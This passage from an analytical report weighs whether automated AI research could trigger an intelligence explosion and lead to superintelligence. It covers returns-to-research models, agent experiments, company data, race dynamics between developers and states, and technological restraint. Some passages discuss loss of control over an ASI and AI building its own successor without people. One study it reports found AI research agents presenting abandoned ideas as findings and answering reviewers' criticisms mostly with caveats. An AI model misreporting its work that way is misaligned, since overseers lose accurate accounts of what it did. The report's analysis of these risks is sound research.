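| 0.8 | 1.19 | 8 years |
| 1 | 1 | 3 years 4 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 years 1 month |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1 year 1 month |

If *r* stayed at 2, an infinite number of doublings would occur within 14 months. That can't happen, because software has limits, and *r* must fall below 1 as software approaches them.

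The equation also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work, but in practice they duplicate one another's efforts and wait for computers. Davidson and Houlden allow for this by multiplying the exponent by a number *p*, which is about 0.3 at their median values. Each doubling then takes 0.90 times as long as the last when *r* is 2, and 1.23 times as long when *r* is 0.5. Progress still speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1, but much more gradually.

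Their simulation begins when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AIs that think 30 times as fast. They estimate that this immediately makes software progress about 8 times faster, with a range of 2 to 32. They give about a 60% chance that software improvements alone produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that they produce more than ten years of progress in that time.

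Most of the gain comes from that first jump. With every parameter at its median, the pace rises by only another 10 to 15% before diminishing returns start to slow it. So if a company managed to automate its research fully, it could make several years of progress in one year without anything like a runaway process.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing past growth in the number of people working on a problem with improvements in the software. Epoch AI did this for computer vision and found that training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of researchers. According to Chan and colleagues, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI, with 90% intervals of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last interval is entirely above 1, the level below which progress would fade.

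Davidson and Houlden started from Epoch AI's 1.4 and ended at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The two figures are close only because large adjustments happened to offset one another:

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: efficiency of training in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the first stage of training count too | 4 |
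| Computing power for experiments would no longer be growing | 3 |
| Researchers would no longer have ever larger machines to find new ideas for | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The first adjustment is based on small experiments and studies of human productivity. Without this adjustment, the final figure would be about 0.6 and progress would fade. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't have much confidence in the specific numbers.

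How quickly AI progress would accelerate is even less certain than whether it would accelerate. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates to get an *r* of about 1.4, and calculate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast within 17 months. But with the same *r* and Davidson and Houlden's *p* of 0.3, each doubling would take 94% as long as the last, and progress would take about six years to become ten times as fast.

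The gap arises because Chan and colleagues ignore shortages of computing power in this calculation, and because Ho and Whitfill's averages imply that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6. Such a large gain is hard to believe in any field, and Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort among the things that would slow AI research. The 17-month figure therefore looks like the fast end of the range.

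All these estimates come from years in which computing power grew very quickly, so they may overstate how much of the progress came from researchers rather than from greater computing power. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high levels of computing power but fairly small ones at low levels. If the supply of chips stopped growing, *r* could be lower than estimated. It could also be higher, because most estimates ignore improvements made after the first stage of training, and one brilliant AI researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

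### Whether computing power would hold AI researchers back

AI systems that do research can multiply much faster than the chips they need for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. If every useful idea needs a large experiment, a million extra AI researchers would mostly wait for chips.

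How much a shortage of chips slows AI research depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. If it can't replace them at all, adding researchers without adding chips doesn't speed up progress. Davidson and Houlden assume it partly can, in which case a 900-fold increase in research labour with the same chips would make software progress 15 times faster. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the trade-off from how AI companies changed their mix of staff and chips as relative prices changed, but their results were inconclusive.

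Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This works only if small experiments stay informative. Suppose an experiment has to be at least a hundredth of the size of a company's largest training run to be useful. Better algorithms make both the experiment and the largest run more efficient, so the company can still run only as many experiments as before. Chan and colleagues conclude that the limited data available would rule out an explosion driven by software alone if experiments have to grow in step with the largest models.

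Nobody knows how much a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow automated AI researchers. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might find better ways to do it. In interviews for *AI 2027*, AI researchers guessed that they would work only 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power, which suggests they could do without many of their experiments. But if a workforce 900 times as large shared the same computing power, each researcher would have a 900th as much, which is far outside the experience of the people interviewed.

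Training time is another constraint. The biggest training runs take three months or more, no matter how skilled the researchers are. A company could keep training an existing model instead of starting again, but Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how much a model can improve this way.

AI may also speed up some parts of the work and not others. If training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which progress is rapid until the part AI hasn't sped up accounts for most of the cost. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. Several well-known researchers have remarked that AI has so far picked only the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easiest improvements.

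Rapid growth looks more likely in a model that includes the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which better AI also helps research in other sectors and raises output, which pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. Infinite growth is impossible, so the useful finding is that a shortage of chips matters less if AI also helps people make and pay for them.

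### Experiments on AI doing research

The equation describes a world in which AI does all the research. To find out how close that world is, researchers have measured how much AI helps people and what it can do alone.

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. They took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. AI has improved a great deal since then. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers in a METR survey published in May 2026 estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. These estimates may be closer to AI's current effect than the trial's result is, but they are self-assessments, and the programmers' self-assessments in the trial were wrong.

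The NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, is closer to AI research. Contributors have made the training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. The Decoder reports that METR estimated each further 1% gain in speed takes people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, though METR considers this figure very uncertain. Most of that time went into ideas that didn't work. METR then had six AI models try to improve on a record from March 2026 with a budget of up to $10,000, enough to pay human contributors for a gain of about 4%. The models made only small contributions.

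Much research, unlike the speedrun, has no score that a computer can calculate for every attempt. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the questions behind two papers that had been submitted to a leading AI conference but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that new data no longer resemble the data a model has learned from. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of AI use and extra computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing them for the conference.

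The agents did all the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken systems and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' main weakness was judgment. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious ideas after weak tests on small datasets, then presented the negative results as findings. They spent less than half of their budget for AI use. Separate AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

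Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in much the same ways. But the study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Developers have since released stronger models. Before the results came in, most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, so the experiment is also a reason not to underestimate AI.

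What the rejections imply for self-improvement depends on how much of AI development is open-ended research, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. If most progress comes from thousands of small improvements that a computer can score, agents with poor judgment could still speed it up a lot. If progress depends on a few people knowing which ideas to pursue, better engineering will help much less.

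Judgment may be improving as well. Anthropic compared its staff's decisions about AI research with Claude's. Cunningham and colleagues report that models from 2025 did better than the staff 50% of the time, and that Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic was testing its own product, and choosing a good next step is easier than keeping a project on course for a week. But the test directly measures the ability that the agents most lacked.

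### What the companies' records show

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that staff copied short snippets of code from chatbots in 2023, and that by 2026 AI agents could write and edit whole files. The table gives the main figures on this change at Anthropic.

| Measure at Anthropic | Result | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approved code written by AI | From a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
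| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times as many in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Research and development work that AI does with only high-level supervision | From 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August | Anthropic, which used its own models to make the ratings |
| Staff's estimate of their productivity with Mythos Preview | About 4 times | Anthropic |
| Growth of Anthropic's capability index since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times as fast | METR, using Anthropic's data |

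The figures get smaller as they get closer to measuring the speed of AI progress. An engineer who merges eight times as much code isn't necessarily eight times as useful, since AI can produce code that nobody needed. The figure of 4 measures only how productive people feel. Only the last row measures the speed of progress, and its margin of error is too wide to establish that the speed has doubled. Some of the increase could also have causes other than AI.

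The 26% of the work that AI does can't account for a doubling by itself. If AI did that share instantly and the rest took as long as before, the company would work only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain has to come from AI helping people with the other 74%.

OpenAI set public targets for automating AI research. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reports that Pachocki expected AI "research interns" by September 2026 and aimed for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September, OpenAI announced that it had met the first target, by its own measurements. It defined an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. This is a much lower standard than the returns equation assumes. People still had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour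 tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

OpenAI's researchers behave as if coding agents are useful. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes a chart showing that the median researcher's daily use of agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 worth by late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise in late July began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. But spending on agents doesn't measure how much they add to research output, and the researchers don't pay for them out of their own pockets.

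Naam's analysis of OpenAI's records, described earlier, points the other way, because the length of task that agents complete reliably has grown slowly. Their success rate on longer tasks has also risen. Together, these trends are better evidence that AI speeds up human researchers than that it will soon replace them.

People disagree about whether self-improvement has begun partly because they define it differently. METR (2026) notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any case of AI helping to build better AI, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or that needs no people. It began long ago by the first definition, but nothing in the companies' records shows that it has begun by either of the two stricter ones.

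### Whether the process can sustain itself

AI could double the speed of research without speeding it up any further. This would bring superintelligence closer, but it wouldn't be an intelligence explosion, in which the pace keeps rising. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask when an acceleration becomes self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stays the same.

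They use Epoch AI's capability index to calculate the effect of one pass through the feedback loop. They estimate from past data that doubling research effort roughly doubles the efficiency of AI algorithms. Doubling that efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. The loop can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, which means each point must raise it by roughly 15%.

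They then compare this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had little measurable effect on engineers' productivity. If AI now makes the staff 4 times as productive, each point has raised productivity by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though they seem to be getting stronger.

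The gain of 4 is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. If the true gain were 2, each point would have added only about 4%. Experiments need chips as well as people, so when staff become more productive, total research effort rises by less than their productivity does.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. No published data can rule out, for example, that the first ten points raised productivity by only 30% in total and the last six supplied the rest of the fourfold gain. Each of those six would then have added about 21%, which is above the threshold.

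The threshold could also be wrong. It is calculated on the assumption that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort has been growing much faster than algorithms have improved, a given increase in effort improves algorithms less than the calculation assumes, and each point on the index would have to add more than 15%. METR's note, by two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and says they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

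Chan and colleagues, citing Cunningham's group, agree that the gains haven't reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it. They urge governments to prepare now, because a process that takes months would leave no time for ordinary lawmaking. That advice makes sense even if an explosion is fairly unlikely, so it is weak evidence of how likely they think one is.

In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gives a more than 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, AI could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. The questions differ, since AI could take over research without tripling that growth if chips were the bottleneck. The forecasters also answered before the advances of 2026.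 Clark has seen more of the evidence than most people, but he helped found a company whose value depends on such progress.

Better data could narrow the range. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents. An easier step would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. Their answers would be guesses, but informed ones, because they weigh researchers against computing power every week.

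### From faster research to superintelligence

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not produce an ASI, because the feedback loop only requires AI to get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow capability, and they think it is more likely to accelerate soon than the broad capabilities that matter to the wider economy. A company could build an AI that is superhuman at programming and mathematics but falls short of ASI because it is ordinary at biology, where experiments are slow. If that AI were good enough at AI research, it might well find a way to teach AI the missing skills, for example by inventing a method that learns from very few examples, but this is speculation.

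If self-improvement fades, ASI-PATH gives a low probability of catastrophe, but the simpler tree in Barrett and Baum's book chapter also has a direct route to ASI, which would stay open. In the chapter's illustrative example, the direct route had a 20% chance of success and the seed AI route 50%, and the whole creation step came to 30%. If poor returns on self-improvement cut the seed AI route to 10%, the creation step would fall to about 14%. But AI that only makes human researchers more productive helps the direct route. If it raised that route's chance from 20% to 40%, with the seed AI route still at 10%, the creation step would come to about 23%, even without an intelligence explosion.

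## What developers, investors and states are doing

Every route to ASI needs funding. In 2017, when GCRI first counted the projects trying to build AGI, most had no more than about 30 staff. By the end of 2025, several of the world's richest companies had named superintelligence as a goal.

### GCRI's counts of AGI projects

The first count, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), found 45 projects in 30 countries. The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 projects in 37 countries. Most of the increase came from better searching. Of the 39 projects that were new to the second survey, 24 had already been active in 2017. The corrected total for 2017 is at least 70, so the number of projects hardly changed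 in those three years.

GCRI used only public information for both surveys, such as conference papers, project websites and news articles. The second survey also used Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GCRI counted a project as active if it had shown any public sign of activity in the previous three years. It left out groups that worked only on deep learning unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. Deep learning is the technique behind today's leading systems, so this rule could exclude a group that was making progress toward AGI without using the term. The surveys would also miss secret projects.

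The 2020 projects fell into three clusters: companies that worked on safety and said they wanted to benefit humanity, academic projects that wanted to advance knowledge, and small private companies with varied goals. The last two clusters did no visible safety work. Of all 72 projects, 38 said they aimed to benefit humanity and 26 to advance knowledge, with some naming both. Only three named profit, although 45 were based at for-profit companies. Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded only explicit statements of goals, so these figures show how projects presented themselves and may be poor evidence of why their owners paid for them.

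Of the 72 projects, 53 had roughly 15 or fewer full-time staff, and only four had 50 or more: OpenAI, Google's DeepMind and two brain research projects in Lausanne that have since ended. Far fewer than 72 could therefore have paid for a serious attempt.

Fitzgerald and colleagues looked carefully for AGI projects at seven large technology companies, including Alibaba, Amazon and Apple, and found none, which is the survey's most dated result.

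### Declared aims

Amadori and colleagues write that the number of efforts explicitly aiming for ASI has "increased markedly". They give four examples rather than a count, and two of the four authors work for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building ASI. But public statements from 2024 and 2025 support the claim.

| Company | What it announced |
|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | On its launch in 2024, that a safe superintelligence would be its only goal and its first product |
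| OpenAI | In January 2025, that it was starting to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence |
| Meta | In mid-2025, a superintelligence laboratory and a plan for "personal superintelligence" for everyone |
| Alibaba | In September 2025, a roadmap from AGI to ASI |
| Microsoft | In November 2025, a team to build "humanist superintelligence" that stays under human control |

These companies don't all mean the same thing by superintelligence. Meta described an assistant that helps each person pursue their own goals. Microsoft said it wanted systems with limits on their autonomy and gave medical diagnosis as an early application. An AI that outperformed every doctor at diagnosis but did nothing else would not meet any definition of ASI that GCRI uses.

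The announcements may also be partly advertising. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, writes in *The AGI Mythology* that the term AGI became central to AI companies' marketing. It also mentions an agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. A very good but otherwise ordinary product could meet that definition. As early as 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues found 39 further projects that claimed to work on AGI but showed little or no sign of it, and suggested that some were using the term to attract attention.

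Still, a company that announces an ASI project for publicity has to hire researchers and buy computers to make the project look real. If the technology works, those researchers might build an ASI whether or not the executives believed in it.

### How ordinary products can pay for ASI

According to the AI Now Institute (2024), OpenAI had no business model before it released the image generator DALL-E and then ChatGPT, and its leaders expected profits to come from AGI. Sam Altman, its chief executive, once told a laughing audience that OpenAI would build AGI and then ask it how to earn a return for investors.

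Companies no longer have to wait for AGI to earn money from AI. In his 2017 survey, Baum worried about what GCRI calls "profit-R&D synergy", in which long-term AGI research also makes money in the short term. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues found only hints of it, but warned that its strength could determine how much AGI research companies do and how willing they are to accept regulation. The Singapore AI Safety Institute reports rapid revenue growth, which suggests that the synergy is now strong.

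A company could finance an ASI without ever deciding to build one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model costs $10 billion to develop and earns $30 billion more than it costs to run. The company can then spend $30 billion on the next model, and if that one earns $90 billion, it can spend $90 billion on the one after. At each stage, the managers only have to believe that a somewhat better model will sell. One of these models might turn out to be an ASI, or be able to build one.

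AI developers sell businesses agents that write and test software, and they can use the same agents to improve their next models. A company that only wanted to sell the best programming tool would therefore also be working towards the self-improvement specialist, one of ASI-PATH's routes to a seed AI.

Revenue can fund this process only while it grows about as fast as the cost of each new model. If a $30 billion model earned only $20 billion, the company would have to borrow, find new investors or accept slower progress. Investors have sometimes funded companies that didn't expect revenue soon. Safe Superintelligence reportedly raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, when it had no product.

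The financial figures vary a lot in quality. Independent auditors check the annual accounts of listed companies, so the spending these companies report is fairly reliable. But the accounts don't separate work on ASI from the servers that run email or online shops. For example, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions more than $53 billion of investment in connection with Alibaba's roadmap, but Alibaba had announced that sum as a three-year budget for all its cloud and AI infrastructure. Even this huge Chinese budget was small by American standards, since Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about as much capital spending in 2024 alone ($52.5 billion).

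Figures for private companies usually come from executives or leaks. A common one is annualised revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If a company's revenue is $1 billion in January and grows by 10% a month, its annualised revenue in December is $34 billion, although it took in only $21 billion that year. Valuations are even less reliable. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion when they bought about 6% of it, and nobody knows whether the rest would have sold at that price.

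These problems matter much more to someone buying shares than to someone estimating whether people are trying to build ASI, because an overvalued company still spends real money on data centres and salaries.

### A race between developers

Fear of rivals gives developers another reason to continue. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race between *n* teams, each with a random skill level between 0 and *μ*. Each team chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI works as intended equals the winner's *s*. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

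A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cost is an extra risk of disaster of *ε* in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

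*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. More rivals and more enmity both make the teams less careful. A larger *μ* makes them more careful, because when skill differs widely, skipping precautions is less likely to change who wins.

The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with *μ* = 2, meaning the best possible team's advantage over the worst is twice what a team gains by dropping all its precautions.

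| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any team's skill | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is generally more dangerous when teams know one another's skill. The leading team then takes only as much care as its lead allows, which is usually little with five teams because the runner-up is close behind. Real developers publish benchmark scores and study one another's products, so they probably know enough about their rivals to make the race more dangerous.

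But more teams can also reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own skill, only the less skilled teams take risks, and a less skilled team seldom wins against many others. With *μ* = 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

All these figures are probabilities of disaster. The model gives no probability that anyone builds the AI because it assumes that somebody does. Teams can choose their precautions but can't stay out of the race. The model does suggest that competition brings ASI sooner, because teams give up precautions that would slow them down. It doesn't address whether they would rather not race at all, and most of the work on that question concerns governments.

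### Whether states would choose to race

The usual argument for a national race is that the first country to build ASI would gain a decisive military advantage, so no great power can risk coming second. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this premise and also assume that governments are rational and understand what ASI could do. They argue that on these assumptions a race defeats its own purpose.

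A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has good reason to attack the leader's data centres before the ASI is finished. The leader would struggle to conceal the power stations, chips and staff its project needs. It gains little from being first if spies can steal the technology, but preventing theft gives rivals more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

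Even if the leader finishes, an ASI that can defeat any army is a threat to its own makers if they lose control of it, and a race leaves little time to learn how to keep control. If they do keep control, the few people in charge of the ASI could overpower their own country's institutions, so an American project meant to protect democracy might end democracy in the United States.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states deciding whether to race to superintelligence face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration of the trust dilemma, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

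With these payoffs, a state needs very little trust in its rival for restraint to be the better choice. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. But this depends on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, a state would need to be at least 50% sure that its rival would hold back, and if it were 11, the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma. A government that believes it can control its ASI, and that its rival can't stop it in time, might well value racing alone at something like 11.

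Katzke and Futerman give an example of this. Suppose American leaders think they have a 10% chance of losing control of an ASI if they build one, but a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will build the ASI. To change their minds, someone would have to convince them that the chance of China building one was below 10%.

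Roussel and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into a model in which two states each decide whether to race or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based loosely on expert surveys. If both states consider a catastrophe bad enough, both pause. If each fears the other's lead more than a catastrophe, both race, which is most likely when neither is ahead. Between these extremes, both would pause in some cases if they trusted each other. In other cases, the leader pauses and the state behind it races because it sees a chance to overtake.

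In this model, doubt about whether ASI can be built makes pausing more attractive. If that is right, the conditions in a creation tree are not independent. Evidence that ASI is possible would raise the first probability in the tree, and it would also encourage states to race, which raises the probability that someone tries to build it.

The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Its model nevertheless assumes that ASI is eventually built. The pause is temporary, and the possible outcomes are a safe win, a safe loss and a catastrophe. The paper therefore supports the claim that self-interested states might delay ASI, but not the stronger claim that they would give it up.

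### What governments say they want

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman, writing soon afterwards, thought the idea had not yet had much influence on military or industrial policy, and that most American policymakers wanted a general lead in technology. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 fits that description. It called for global dominance in AI through lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and exports of American systems. A later order renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in federal documents without changing that goal.

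China's government published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 focuses on getting factories, hospitals and public services to use AI, with a target of 90% adoption of AI agents and similar products by 2030. Neither that policy nor the American plan set superintelligence as a goal.

GCRI's surveys also found little military interest. In 2020, nine of the 72 projects had military connections, mostly grants for basic research. Fitzgerald and colleagues saw no public evidence that any armed force was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, though they noted that such a programme would probably be classified. At that time, six of the nine projects with a presence in China also had one in the United States, so researchers in the two countries were cooperating more than competing.

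A government can help someone build superintelligence without wanting it. A government that wants the strongest AI industry will help its companies get land, electricity and chips, and some of those companies say they are aiming for superintelligence.

### Reasons not to build

Companies also have reasons to stop short of ASI, because an accident can ruin a business. In October 2023, a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service fourteen months later. Fear of lawsuits and regulators should make AI developers careful too.

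Liability works less well for the largest disasters, however, because a company can't lose more than it owns, and no one could sue after human extinction. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders bear at most a tenth of the cost.

Developers could also hold back because they fear losing control of an ASI, and many do fear it. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies continued to build more capable systems. Distrust of one another may help explain this. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with maximum enmity prefers its own AI with a 90% risk of disaster to a rival's completely safe AI. The same motive can have some effect on less hostile developers.

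Investors can doubt that scaling up current approaches will produce AGI and still fund developers, because a 5% chance of earning a hundred times one's money is an excellent bet on average, even though it usually fails. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* cites a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates the advances of 2026, however, and developers don't rely only on scaling.

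Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations need time to change how they work. They also think businesses will mostly want AI that people can supervise, because unpredictable systems make poor products. In their view, companies can make plenty of money from AI that is neither fully general nor fully autonomous, and a growing share of human work will be directing it.

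Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that most customers don't need a superintelligence. A hospital that wants help with X-rays doesn't need a machine that is also the world's best military strategist. But so far, developers have found it profitable to train one general model and sell it for thousands of uses. Customers also pay for autonomy, since an agent that can work alone for a day saves more labour than one that needs help every ten minutes. And an AI company has its own use for superhuman AI researchers, even if it never sells them. The argument therefore describes how most people will use AI better than it describes what a few developers will build.

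In the invented creation tree at the start, the chance that someone tries to build ASI with enough resources, given that ASI is possible, is 90%. There seems to be no serious doubt that someone is trying, at least for now, but nobody knows what an ASI would cost, so we can't tell whether the resources are enough. Raising the 90% to 99% would increase the probability of the whole creation step only from 30% to 33%.

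The number of developers has a larger effect on whether the attempts continue. Suppose there are five, and each has a 30% chance of giving up within ten years. If they decide independently, the chance that all five give up is 0.3^5, or about 0.2%. But the developers share many investors, customers and chip suppliers. If there were a 10% chance of a crash that made all five give up, the chance of them all giving up would be at least 10%.

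## Attempts to prevent or delay it

The creation tree at the start uses an invented 30% chance that somebody stops an otherwise successful attempt to build ASI. To replace that figure with a real estimate, an analyst can look at how people have treated other tempting technologies and at what governments and developers are doing about ASI.

### Technologies people have given up

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects cases of technological restraint, meaning decisions to hold back indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from using it. His *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* (2022) gives a sample of his list, which he puts at about 160 candidates. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon, even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000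 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, cancelled a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think".

The list can't be used to estimate how often restraint happens, because it doesn't count the tempting technologies that people built. Some entries also have little to do with restraint. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years, apparently because nobody thought of it. But Maas points out that restraint is also easy to undercount, because abandoned projects leave few records and people who hear of one tend to assume it would never have worked.

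Nuclear weapons programmes are easier to count. Maas reports that states undertook or considered about 31 to 38 of them and abandoned most. Ten states have built their own bombs, so roughly 70% of the programmes stopped short of a bomb. South Africa built six and then dismantled them. Protection from allies, US pressure on South Korea and Taiwan, and inspections that could detect missing reactor fuel all helped. Restraint failed where a government felt threatened enough to accept almost any hardship, as in Pakistan and North Korea. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan also sold the technology to others.

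A 70% rate of abandonment doesn't mean there is a 70% chance of preventing ASI. The bomb already existed when Sweden gave up its programme. Nobody had stopped the first project, which a ban on ASI would have to do. Death dust is a better comparison in this respect because every country that worked on it gave it up, though none of them seems to have needed it much.

Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born in 1996, and thirty years later there is still no verified human clone. Many people expected one sooner. A company called Clonaid claimed in 2002 that a cloned baby had been born, but it never produced any proof. Dozens of countries forbid human reproductive cloning, and the UN General Assembly called for a ban in a nonbinding declaration in 2005. But there was also little incentive to clone people. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, which would be a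 horrifying success rate in humans, and most couples who want a child have better options.

The history of germline editing, which makes heritable changes to an embryo's genes, shows that a small team with ordinary laboratory equipment can break a norm that most scientists keep. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared it irresponsible to use the technique to make babies until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited, and a third child followed. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

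AI Impacts, which runs the surveys of AI researchers, has also studied cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of the harm to others (*Resisted Technological Temptations Project*). Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three of these cases: nuclear power, geoengineering, and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

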